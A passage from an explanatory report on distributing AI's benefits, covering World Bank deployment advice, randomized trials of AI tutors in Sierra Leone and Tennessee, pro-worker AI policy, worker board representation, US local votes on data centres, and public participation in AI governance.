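Sanders argues that AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity, but only Americans would receive his dividend. If his fund paid out 4 percent a year to everyone in the world, each person would get about $34. That is little to an American, but for someone who lives on less than $3 a day it is more than 11 days' income.

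Other countries can't easily copy the plan, because they have few large AI companies to tax. *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026), an article from Britain's Institute for the Future of Work, calls the British problem "different, and more hazardous". In the model by Growiec and colleagues, income that flows to foreign owners makes a country look more equal, because the rich people who receive it live elsewhere, but leaves the country poorer.

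Any country can tax the AI services its people buy, and many already have a value-added tax that could do this. Britain can also bargain over its electricity and land. Poorer countries have less to tax or bargain with. In a country of 50 million people where one person in ten spends $60 a year on AI, a 20 percent tax would raise $60 million, or $1.20 per person.

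## How could AI be deployed so that more people benefit from using it?

Developers, schools and governments influence who gains from AI when they decide which languages a tool covers, which phones it runs on, who helps people use it, and whether it assists workers or does their jobs. These decisions take effect earlier than taxes and public funds, which divide the money from AI after companies have earned it. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* examines these choices in low- and middle-income countries, where 6.8 billion people live.

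### Adopt, adapt, then advance

The World Bank describes three ways for a country to benefit from AI, each more expensive than the last. A country can adopt existing tools as they are, adapt them to local languages, laws and conditions, or advance the technology by building leading models. Few countries can afford to build leading models. The Bank projects that five American companies will spend about $775 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's GDP. It therefore advises most countries to start by adopting existing tools and to put most of their effort into adapting them.

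Adopting an AI tool without adapting it to local conditions often disappoints because the model reflects the place its training data came from. In Nigeria, an AI tool for clinicians recommended too many laboratory tests because it had learned what doctors order in rich countries. Another tool, which checks eye photographs for diabetic damage, rejected more than a fifth of nurses' pictures because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images.

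Adapting a tool can be as simple as connecting an existing model to local documents, or it can mean retraining an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) on local speech. Groups in Latin America and Southeast Asia have retrained such models to make the regional models Latam-GPT and SEA-LION. Retraining depends on foreign companies continuing to release open-weight models, and the World Bank finds that the open share of notable new models has fallen steadily since 2020.

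### Small AI

"Small AI" can mean a small model that runs on a phone without an internet connection, or a tool that does one narrow job. A small AI tool can even use a large model in a distant data centre, provided that people can reach it by voice call or text from a basic phone. Many more people in poor countries own a basic phone than a smartphone, and voice calls also suit people who cannot read. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) presents small AI tools as a way round poor infrastructure.

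In the Indian state of Telangana, an AI system gave small farmers weather forecasts early enough to change their plans. The World Bank reports that some raised their spending on the farm by as much as a third, while others saved up to $560 each. Both responses can be sensible, since a farmer who expects good rain has reason to buy more seed, and one who expects a bad season can keep the money. These figures are the largest effects, so the typical farmer gained less.

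Cough Against TB, which the nonprofit Wadhwani AI developed with India's tuberculosis programme, uses the sound of a person's cough to assess whether they need a proper test. It flagged nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Its usefulness also depends on how many healthy people it flags. Suppose health workers screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis, and the tool wrongly flags a fifth of the healthy ones. It would find 90 of the 100 cases with 2,070 tests, compared with 10,000 if everyone were tested. If it wrongly flagged three fifths of the healthy people, finding those 90 cases would take 6,030 tests.

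A randomized trial across 40 health facilities in Kenya found that mothers with access to PROMPTS, a chatbot for mothers, learned more and sought care more often. This is good evidence that the chatbot changed behaviour, but not yet that it improved health. According to the World Bank, only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

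### Which jobs could benefit?

The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates how many existing jobs generative AI could automate and how many it could make more productive.

| | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs AI could automate | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Jobs AI could make more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

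In poorer countries, AI could assist 3.6 workers for each one it could replace, compared with 1.3 in rich countries. The Bank concludes that developing countries face less risk from AI than rich countries do and could gain nearly as much.

The estimates describe what AI could do with the tasks in each job, but AI can only assist workers who have access to it. If a quarter of the workers whom AI could assist in a poor country used it, 4 percent of all workers would benefit, compared with 9 percent if half did in a rich country. About 79 percent of jobs in poorer countries are in neither row, since much of the work there is manual. Those workers can still benefit from better advice as patients, parents or farmers.

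The jobs at risk are also important beyond their number, because office and call-centre work has been a route into the middle class in countries such as India and the Philippines. The World Bank cites a 39 percent drop in 2025 in the work that clients on a big freelancing website sent to poorer countries. Other research finds that AI has had no measurable effect on outsourcing, or could increase it.

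AI could also make poorer economies catch up more slowly. In the most optimistic scenario the World Bank cites, AI raises yearly potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in advanced economies, but only from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. If those rates lasted, developing economies would need about 56 years to double in size relative to advanced ones, compared with about 25 years without AI. People in both groups would still be richer than without AI. About two thirds of the difference in expected productivity gains comes from advanced economies adopting AI more widely, so better deployment could narrow that difference.

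### Power, connections and skills

In 2024, 32 percent of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68 percent had no consistent internet access. In the same region, 89 percent of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. An AI tutor that communicates in writing is of little use to those children, even if they have tablets.

Unreliable technology can be nearly as bad as none. In Mali, making a health workers' phone app more reliable more than doubled the chance that they completed the expected number of home visits. Businesses face different obstacles. Among firms in six developing countries, the most common reasons for not using AI, or not using more of it, were a lack of information and money. A government can help with the lack of information by providing a directory of tools that work, which takes far less time than connecting a village to the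 grid.

The World Bank wants governments to invest in electricity, broadband and basic education first, and to add computing power and local-language data as they can. This order makes sense because the basic investments are useful even if AI turns out to be less useful than expected. Electricity, for example, also powers a school's lights and fans.

### Three trials of AI tutors

AI tutors are a good test of how deployment matters because companies can offer nearly the same software anywhere. Three randomized trials published in 2026 had very different results.

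Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 state-supported schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes used the Gemini chatbot in two of their four weekly lessons. Teachers planned and introduced each lesson, students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what it had learned. Teachers in both groups received the same training.

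*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed about 2,700 students in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Students who were behind in mathematics already had daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, they spent these sessions practising on the Khan Academy website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, one click away. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but does not give the answer.

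The third trial, *The effects of course-integrated AI tutoring on student performance and engagement* (Jing Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested AI tutors built into courses at a US university. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) cites it among studies in which students did worse after receiving a generic chatbot or a centrally designed tool. The table compares the two school trials.

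| Trial | Size and length | Effect of the AI programme | Where it would move an average student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 students, eight weeks | Test scores up 0.26 standard deviations | From 50th to 60th percentile |
| Tennessee | About 2,700 students, two school years | Test scores up 0.06 to 0.08 a year | From 50th to 52nd or 53rd |

The estimate for Sierra Leone is imprecise. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49, a range that includes the Tennessee result, so the effects in the two trials may be closer than the headline estimates. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists 1,423 students with results from both tests, so about a fifth of those who enrolled are missing. Google was also evaluating its own product, although an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests without knowing which students had used it.

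Khan Academy's founder, Khan, emphasizes a higher figure for Tennessee in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. His figure is a gain of 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. That is a fair guide to what the programme does for a student who stays in it, but a school district deciding whether to buy it should give more weight to the lower figure, because students move in and out of remedial classes.

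### Why did the results differ?

One explanation is how much students used the tutors. In Sierra Leone, 69 percent of students in the Gemini classes used the tutor for at least 12 hours, and the average was about 15 hours. In Tennessee, nearly all students (96 percent) tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it on about one practice day in three. Students asked for its help in only 17 percent of sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way".

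In January 2026, Khan Academy made its AI tutor, Khanmigo, open by itself shortly after the page loaded, but students sent no more messages than before. An AI tutor is harder for students to ignore when a teacher makes a conversation with it part of the lesson, as in Sierra Leone.

The comparison groups also differed. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, classes without Gemini had ordinary lessons. In Tennessee, the comparison groups in 14 of the 18 schools used other mathematics software. Oreopoulos and Low found gains about as large as they would expect from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so Khanmigo may have added very little.

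AI tools may help students more when their own instructors design them. In a trial by Li and colleagues, instructors designed AI tools for the classes they taught. Some made simulated clients for students to interview, and others made tutors that gave hints or set practice questions. Over three semesters and 7,200 students, average exam scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. Li and colleagues think their results were better than those of earlier trials because instructors know their students and could keep improving the tools.

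The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that the instructors' designs made the difference. Li and colleagues counted only supervised exams in which students could not use AI. This rule was sensible, but they adopted it after registering their plan. The instructors had also volunteered to design an AI tool, so they were probably more enthusiastic than average. The trial averaged results across many different designs and was too small to show which of them worked.

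Studies that vary one feature at a time are more informative. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 6,000 middle-school students who practised mathematics in different ways. Results on a later test were most promising when the AI tutor was part of a routine that kept students on a topic until they had mastered it, though the gains were only marginally significant. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal) covers 83 government boarding schools in India that all had Khan Academy, and attributes the learning gains to extra support and supervision.

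Getting students to use an AI tutor more doesn't always raise their achievement. LA School Report describes Stanford research in which children averaged two to five minutes a week on an AI tutor instead of the expected hour. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) found that younger children used an AI reading tutor more when a human tutor was with them. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the human support in Robinson and colleagues' trials raised use but not achievement.

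The technology itself seems good enough to help students learn. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains for students preparing for the GRE, a US graduate school entrance exam. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) combines 14 other experiments and finds an average gain of 0.19. These results may not carry over to a class of reluctant 12-year-olds using tablets, since neither paper studied a similar setting.

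### Stronger students gained most

In Sierra Leone, the benefit was 0.195 larger for each additional standard deviation in a student's starting score. If the average student gained 0.26, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. The gap between those two students would have widened by 0.39 in eight weeks.

Google and Fab AI say that this is common in educational technology and the opposite of what they want. They suspect that weak reading, little experience with computers and low motivation hold some students back, and don't expect better models alone to solve these problems. The Tennessee trial found no clear difference between stronger and weaker students, but all of them had been placed in remedial classes.

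Whether such a tool promotes inclusion depends on what its users' progress is compared with. The weakest students in Sierra Leone probably learned slightly more than they would have without Gemini, but fell further behind their classmates. The wider gap may not matter if the aim is for everyone to understand fractions, but it matters a great deal if students are competing for limited places in senior secondary school. A school could give the slowest readers a spoken tutor, or more of the teacher's time while stronger students work alone.

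### Free access for a whole country

The simplest proposal for widening use is for governments to buy AI access for everyone, or for all students. Estonia has done this on a small scale through its AI Leap programme, which began in September 2025 with about 20,000 upper-secondary students. Enrolment is a poor measure of benefit, since nearly every student in Tennessee tried Khanmigo but few used it seriously. Use has grown rapidly in South Korea, but better Korean-language models arrived alongside the government's programmes, so it is unclear how much of the growth the programmes caused.

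Google and Fab AI note that voluntary use of new tools often stays near 5 percent. If a government pays $15 a year for each student, roughly what the Tennessee programme cost, and 5 percent use the tool properly, it spends $300 for each student who does. If it spends another $20 per student on training and supervision, and use reaches the 69 percent seen in Sierra Leone, that figure falls to about $51.

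Human tutoring costs far more, often several thousand dollars a year, but it raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. For $3,000, a school could give one student a human tutor or give 200 students the software, which would raise each student's score by about 0.07 standard deviations. The software produces much more learning in total, but a child who is two years behind may still need a human tutor. A school that spends its whole budget on software could leave that child nearly as far behind.

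The World Bank also suggests offering AI tools as public infrastructure, modeled on Brazil's Pix payment system. Brazil's central bank launched Pix in November 2020 and required larger banks to offer it. By 2024, about three quarters of Brazilians were using it, according to a central bank survey. People had an obvious reason to join because Pix let them pay friends and shops instantly and for free. A public AI service would need an equally clear use, such as helping people fill in benefits claims, and it would cost more to run because every answer uses computing power.

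### Public computing and open models

Small companies and universities can't adapt models without chips to run them on. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 percent of the world's people and 0.6 percent of its data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank. India's government subsidises computing for start-ups and researchers. In 2025 it said it had made more than 38,000 chips available at 65 rupees, or about 75 US cents, an hour. A start-up that needs 5,000 chip-hours to train a speech model would pay $3,750, compared with $12,500 if the commercial price were $2.50 an hour.

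The number of chips on offer doesn't show whether people who had been left out are using AI. The subsidy goes first to those who already know how to train a model, and farmers benefit only if someone builds something they want. A government could attach conditions, such as cheaper computing for projects in neglected languages, but officials would then have to choose among applicants.

The World Bank warns countries that lack reliable electricity against putting data centres ahead of basic services. A local data centre would still run on foreign chips, and it might raise electricity prices. The Bank prefers regional centres that several countries pay for together, running open-weight models. Open-weight models keep working if a supplier raises its prices or leaves the country, but whoever runs them has to handle the security and maintenance that a company would otherwise provide. Anyone can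 also remove their safeguards, and the developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### Steering AI towards assisting workers

Erik Brynjolfsson, who worked on the customer-support study described earlier, argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that the industry is wrong to focus on building machines that imitate people. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson argues that machines that imitate people can replace them, and that workers who are easy to replace lose both their pay and their power to demand a better arrangement. He calls this a trap because people who have lost that power can't easily change their situation.

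He also thinks imitation limits how much a society can gain. If inventors in ancient Greece had automated every job of their time, the Greeks would have had plenty of pots, tunics and horse-drawn carts, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the improvement since then has come from people doing things that nobody could do before.

In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue for AI that gives workers new tasks and extends what they can do, such as a system that helps an electrician diagnose an unfamiliar fault. Autor and other colleagues have found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 did jobs that did not exist in 1940. Such new work has helped to keep labour in demand as machines took over old tasks.

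They propose several tools:

- Equal taxes on employing people and on buying equipment or software.
- Public funding for research on technology that complements workers.
- A centre of AI expertise inside government, which could also advise on what public schools and health programmes should buy.
- Limits on workplace surveillance, and more say for workers over how employers use technology.

The World Bank reports that American firms pay less than 5 percent tax on automation equipment and software, but have paid an average of 25 percent in payroll and income taxes on workers doing the same tasks. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 before tax and software that does the same job costs $55,000. At tax rates of 25 and 5 percent, the worker costs $62,500 and the software $57,750, so the firm automates, even though the software takes more resources to do the same work. If both were taxed at 15 percent,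 the worker would cost $57,500 and the software $63,250, and the firm would keep the worker.

This reform prevents only automation that is barely worth doing. If the software cost $20,000, the government would need a tax of almost 190 percent to save the job, and would give up a large real saving. As AI gets cheaper, fewer decisions will be close enough for a modest tax change to matter. The World Bank's advice to poorer countries not to make software artificially cheaper than hiring is still sound, because they have millions of young people entering the workforce.

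### Can a government tell assisting from replacing?

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, replied to Brynjolfsson in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's task can create opportunities for many others. Satellite navigation replaced the knowledge of streets that London taxi drivers spend years acquiring, which let people without that knowledge drive for a living. An official who had classified it in advance as either replacing drivers or assisting them would have been only partly right. The three economists think policymakers should look at what happens to workers, not at whether a tool automates something.

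The same tool can also have different effects in different places. Software that reads medical images might replace a radiologist in Toronto, but in a district without one it lets a nurse do something new. In Bangladesh, AI-assisted imaging raised the number of patients screened each day for a complication of diabetes by nearly 40 percent. Even a tool that clearly assists people can reduce employment if customers don't buy more, as in the earlier example of the accounting firm that needed only eight people to do the work of ten.

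This objection is strong against a list of approved and forbidden technologies but weaker against the other tools. Equal taxes don't require officials to classify anything. A health ministry that buys an AI system can require in the contract that it work when nurses use it, and can check a year later how many patients they saw. Governments can also track employment separately in occupations where AI mostly does the work and in those where it mostly assists, as the American payroll study described earlier did. If AI eventually does the nurse's part better too, steering will have done little more than delay the displacement of workers.

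### What is the cost of waiting?

Each of these choices trades some speed for wider benefit, but the delays differ enormously.

| Choice | Main cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for basic phones | Fewer features | Little |
| Adapting to local languages and clinics | Data and skilled staff | Months or longer |
| Training teachers to lead AI lessons | Staff time; five to six hours each in Sierra Leone | Weeks |
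| Electricity and internet for every school | Large public investment | Years |
| Steering research towards assisting workers | Some useful automation arrives later | Years before results |

A government can work on several measures at once. It can offer AI advice by voice call while it builds power lines, and improve the advice as it collects recordings of local speech. The choice between speed and care is hardest in testing, because people may suffer while a useful tool waits for approval.

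Suppose a diagnostic tool has a 70 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 30 percent chance of causing 500 extra deaths a year, because it misses cases that nurses would have caught. If the government introduces it everywhere at once and never checks the results, the expected saving is 550 lives a year. If it instead tests the tool in a tenth of clinics for a year, then expands or drops it based on the results, the expected saving is 55 lives in the first year and 700 in each later year. The trial therefore saves more lives in total only from the fifth year on, and by then the tool may be several versions out of date. A ten-week trial would save more lives in total within about ten months.

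The trial in Sierra Leone took nine weeks, including staggered starts, and Google replaced the model partway through without stopping the trial. Google and Fab AI defend short trials by arguing that schools have to decide now. But because the trial was so short, nobody knows whether the students kept their gains.

The right pace also depends on how hard a mistake would be to undo. A school that tries an AI tutor in half of its mathematics lessons can return to ordinary teaching the following term. A benefits office that closes its telephone line, or a town whose clinic has dismissed its nurses, can't reverse course as quickly. Keeping the old service open during the first year costs money, but it lets a government introduce the new one sooner.

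## How could people affected by AI get a say in it?

In the earlier example, a company opened a free AI clinic without consulting the town, and the old clinic closed. If residents had held power over the decision, they might have kept some of the nurses or won compensation. That power could have taken several forms.

| Form | How it would work for the clinic | What residents still couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
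| Consultation | The company holds a public meeting, then decides for itself | Make the company change anything |
| Vote | Residents choose between the old clinic and the new one | Choose an option that isn't on the ballot |
| Veto | The new clinic can't open without residents' consent | Decide what the company proposes instead |
| Part ownership of the decision | Residents hold two of the five seats on the board that runs the clinic | Win if the other three members vote together |

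An advisory referendum works as a consultation if officials can ignore the result, even though people vote in it. People can help make a decision without owning shares, although shares held through a public fund can also carry votes.

A veto can be worth money even if nobody uses it. The new clinic earns its shareholders $300,000 a year and saves the national insurer the same amount, but leaves the town $575,000 a year worse off. If residents could veto the clinic, they could ask for $575,000 a year to accept it. The company couldn't afford that alone, but the company and the insurer together could pay it and have $25,000 left over.

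### The "Right to AI"

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that everyone has a right to help govern AI, whereas Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue only that everyone has a claim to benefit from it. This "Right to AI" would entitle people and communities to help decide what AI systems are for, what data they use and which risks are acceptable. It goes further than a right to an explanation, which lets one person question a result but leaves the system as it was. The idea comes from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who wrote in 1968 that residents have a right to shape their city rather than leaving it to experts and markets.

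Mushkani and colleagues offer four reasons for giving people a say in AI. AI influences who gets a loan or a university place, and democracies normally give people some input into such decisions. Models can misrepresent minorities whose values are rare in the training data. If a few companies control the systems that filter information, they could narrow the range of ideas people encounter. The fourth reason is that the public produced much of the training data.

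They also adapt a ladder of participation that Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser, published in 1969. Arnstein's eight rungs ran from manipulation to citizen control, and she classed consultation as tokenism. The new ladder has four tiers:

- **Consumer-based.** People use AI products and can fill in a survey.
- **Led by private organisations.** Companies collect feedback and decide what to do with it.
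- **Government-controlled.** The law sets standards and may require public consultation.
- **Citizen-controlled.** Communities own training data through trusts, and citizens' assemblies oversee how organisations use AI. In fields such as medicine, the community would set the aims and specialists would handle the technical details.

The order of the top two tiers is debatable. An assembly of 100 people may have more direct control than voters do, but adult citizens can usually vote, and most people will never sit on an assembly. Mushkani and colleagues accept that local bodies may lack expertise or favour local prejudices, and they present participation as an addition to markets and regulation. The first steps they propose are modest, such as local AI councils that start by giving advice and gain authority over time. They don't address who would pay, which they leave for later research.

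### Workers on the board

Germany has required many companies to put workers' representatives on their boards since the early 1950s. In 1994 it dropped the rule for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones, where workers held a third of the seats. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after the change.

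Jäger and his colleagues found that companies with worker directors built up more capital, such as machinery, and outsourced less of their work. Economic theory had given reasons to expect less investment, because owners might fear that workers would use their seats to claim the returns. The companies did not pay higher wages, though, and their workers gained no larger share of the companies' success. With a third of the seats, worker directors can speak and see the accounts, but the shareholders' directors can always outvote them.

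Finland introduced a similar right in 1991 for companies with at least 150 employees. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found that workers there were no less likely to quit afterwards, and that any gains in pay, health or job security were small. Interviews suggested that the representatives mainly helped managers and staff share information.

These results give reason to doubt that a minority of board seats would win workers a much larger share of the gains from AI. They are also evidence against the fear that giving workers a say would stop companies from adopting AI.

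Bargaining over AI is newer, and there is less evidence about its effects. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI and makes them disclose when material they give writers was generated by it. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees. The strike worked because studios needed writers, and better AI could weaken that leverage.

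German works councils, which staff elect in individual workplaces, have something closer to a veto. An employer needs the council's agreement or an arbitration ruling to introduce technology that monitors staff. Since 2021, a council assessing an AI system has also been able to call in an outside expert at the employer's expense.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed about 5,300 workers in manufacturing and finance in 2022. Workers whose employers consulted staff about new technology were more likely to report that AI had improved their working conditions. Employers who consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways, so consultation may explain only part of the difference.

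### American towns vote on data centres

Local communities have recently had a much more direct say. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tally, lists 28 measures to limit development and 13 to allow or support it. Voters passed 27 of the 28 and rejected all 13.

*Voters across the country reject data centers* (Times Republican, 2026) reports that residents objected to data centres because of energy costs, pollution, noise, water use and the loss of farmland. Tax breaks are a less visible cost. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research projecting that Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres will cost almost $3.3 billion. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces the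 opposition partly to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution and lack of public oversight at a facility that Elon Musk's company xAI had built.

Many people were also angry about how officials had made the decisions. In Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people, resident Michael Swartz said people learned of a data centre about three weeks before construction began. The mayor had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the developer, Applied Digital, two months earlier. The company says it holds far more public meetings than the law requires (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*).

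In return, towns could expect jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Earlier in the year, the Wisconsin suburb of DeForest turned down a $12 billion project even though its developer had promised a broader package of local spending and safeguards than any before it (Kertscher, 2026, *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project*). In a poll cited by Times Republican, only 11 percent of Americans said they would support an AI data centre in their community.

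Some kinds of measure gave voters more power than others. The table uses Montminy's count of all 50 measures in 2026, three of which go to a vote in December.

| Kind of measure | Number | What a successful campaign against data centres wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or moratorium | 24 | A binding limit, sometimes for only six or twelve months |
| Advisory question | 10 | A public statement that officials can ignore |
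| Vote on a particular project | 9 | A decision about one site |
| Rules for approving projects | 7 | Conditions on future projects, or a veto over large ones |

In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 percent of voters opposed data centres in an advisory referendum (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). In Janesville, Wisconsin, 63 percent backed a binding rule that voters must approve any plan worth more than $450 million at a former General Motors site (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*). Business groups told Schulz that the rule would drive investment elsewhere, and the site, which needs a $30 million clean-up, has already stood empty for two decades. Monterey Park, California, had already gone further by banning data centres in June. A campaigner told Governing that future city councils would be unable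 to overturn the ban. This would protect residents if developers won over a council, but it would also make it harder for the city to accept a better offer later.

The one exception was Harwood, where opponents of data centres lost a vote on giving residents more of a say. The measure would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large project. It wouldn't have decided whether to have data centres, or affected the one already under way. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the mayor had argued the requirements would be too expensive for so small a city.

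A local vote also leaves out most of the people it affects. Suppose a data centre would cost each of a town's 1,000 adults $500 a year and be worth $2 a year to each of a million AI users elsewhere. The users would gain $2 million and the town would lose $500,000. With a veto, the town could demand $1,000 a year per adult, and both the town and the users could still come out ahead. If the town refuses at any price, the users lose more than the town saves. If the company then builds in a poorer town with less organised residents, the veto has only moved the harm. People in the next town may also pay higher electricity bills without having had a vote.

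### A thousand people write rules for a chatbot

The affected community is harder to define for an AI model used worldwide. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", written principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants could suggest rules on an online platform and vote on one another's suggestions. They produced 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

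The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a second constitution. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own version. The public version put more weight on being objective and accessible, and more often described good behaviour instead of listing things to avoid.

Anthropic then trained two small models, one on each constitution. They did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who talked to them rated them as similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, including disability and age.

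The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. In 2024 the company added a principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude models. On the Right to AI ladder, this belongs to the tier where companies collect feedback and decide what to do with it. The organisers also left out statements that divided the participants, so the exercise did not show how to settle disputes. No one outside the United States took part, but Mushkani and colleagues describe a separate project, PRISM, that surveyed 1,500 people internationally and found that views on how AI should behave differed across cultures.

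### The case against participatory AI

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, made the best-known case against this kind of exercise in his 2022 article "Against 'Democratizing AI'". He supports public deliberation about how to govern AI, but rejects the idea that more participation is always better. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) summarises his argument and replies to it.

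Himmelreich objects that participation takes a lot of money and time, and can produce worse decisions when participants know less than experts. He thinks it is worth these drawbacks only where a decision needs democratic approval because the decision coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives or draws them into a shared system of cooperation. In his view, AI does none of these things by itself. A tax office can coerce people whether or not it uses AI, and if a hiring system discriminates, the cause is the society around it. He also doubts that democracy is a good remedy for injustice, presumably because majorities can be unjust.

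Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is expensive and that involving everyone is neither practical nor desirable, so they want representative groups to take part instead. But they think Himmelreich's view of coercion is too narrow, because banks, hospitals and courts now use AI so widely that people can't opt out. They consider this a kind of coercion even if no single system forces anyone to do anything. They also argue that we can't separate a system's effects from those of society, because developers' choices matter. For example, a developer who decides what counts as "fair" in a lending model affects which groups get loans.

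The reply about fairness seems stronger than the reply about coercion. People can't opt out of electricity either, but few think residents should help design electrical transformers. Instead, people expect an elected government to regulate the power company, which is close to what Himmelreich recommends. Defining fairness is different because engineers have no special expertise in it. The Anthropic exercise also suggests that public input on values needn't make a model less capable, though it provides little evidence about whether the public could make good technical decisions.

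### Consultations that can't end in "no"

Other critics support participation but object to how developers use it. Maas and Moreno Inglés point out that when developers ask people to help design an AI system, refusing it is rarely an option. Bondre, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich, explains that this is because developers have usually won funding to deliver a technical product, and their jobs and deadlines depend on it, so it is hard for even a well-run consultation to end in a decision not to build it.

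Bondre gives the example of job-placement services in Danish municipalities. Data scientists assumed their task was to build software to profile unemployed people, while caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions in how the service was organised. If the data scientists had consulted the caseworkers only about the software's design, nobody would have discussed those contradictions. She recommends involving people while the problem is still open and they can still say no. The law rarely requires this. She notes that the European Union's AI Act doesn't explicitly require participation, even in its provisions on assessing how AI affects people's rights.

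Votes on data centres show the value of being able to refuse them. According to Rogelberg, OpenAI and other companies began promising towns more benefits as restrictions on data centres spread.

People can also take part and gain very little. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, imagine Thuy, a Vietnamese activist who helps a technology company label photographs of Vietnamese cultural objects. The company pays her once. Its image generator gets better at depicting Vietnam, and the company puts it behind a paywall, so Thuy's community has to pay for an improvement it helped to make. Textbook publishers who once paid Vietnamese advisers may now use the generator instead.

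Suppose the company pays 200 contributors $100 each, or $20,000 in total, and 5,000 people in their community then subscribe at $10 a month. The subscribers pay the company $600,000 in the first year. They may still be better off, since they chose to buy the product, but the contributors have no say over its price or uses and receive none of the revenue.

The story is hypothetical, but Mushkani and colleagues mention a partly similar real case, in which volunteers built translation datasets for more than 30 African languages and outside organisations later repackaged some of that work as products. One remedy is for a community to keep control of its data and license it, as Māori groups in New Zealand have tried to do. This works best when the developer can't easily get similar data elsewhere.

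### Do people value a say for itself?

People might want a say because it leads to better decisions, or because they value taking part whatever the result. Maas and Moreno Inglés call these the instrumental and intrinsic reasons for participation.

Some evidence suggests that giving affected people a say can lead to better decisions. In the WeBuildAI project, donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations helped design an algorithm that decides where donated food goes. When researchers ran it on past donations, it sent more food to areas with high poverty and poor access to food than staff had. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show whether people would eat better in practice.

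The best-known evidence for the intrinsic reason comes from Switzerland, where the cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a public vote. In 2000 the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer compared about 6,000 residents and found that people in cantons with stronger voting rights were more satisfied with their lives. For each extra point on a six-point index of these rights, the share of people who were completely satisfied was about 2.8 percentage points higher.

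Better government could explain this, so Frey and Stutzer also looked at foreign residents, who live under the same local policies but generally can't vote. Foreigners gained less than citizens, which suggests part of the benefit comes from the right to participate. But foreigners differ from citizens in other ways, and may also benefit less from local services.

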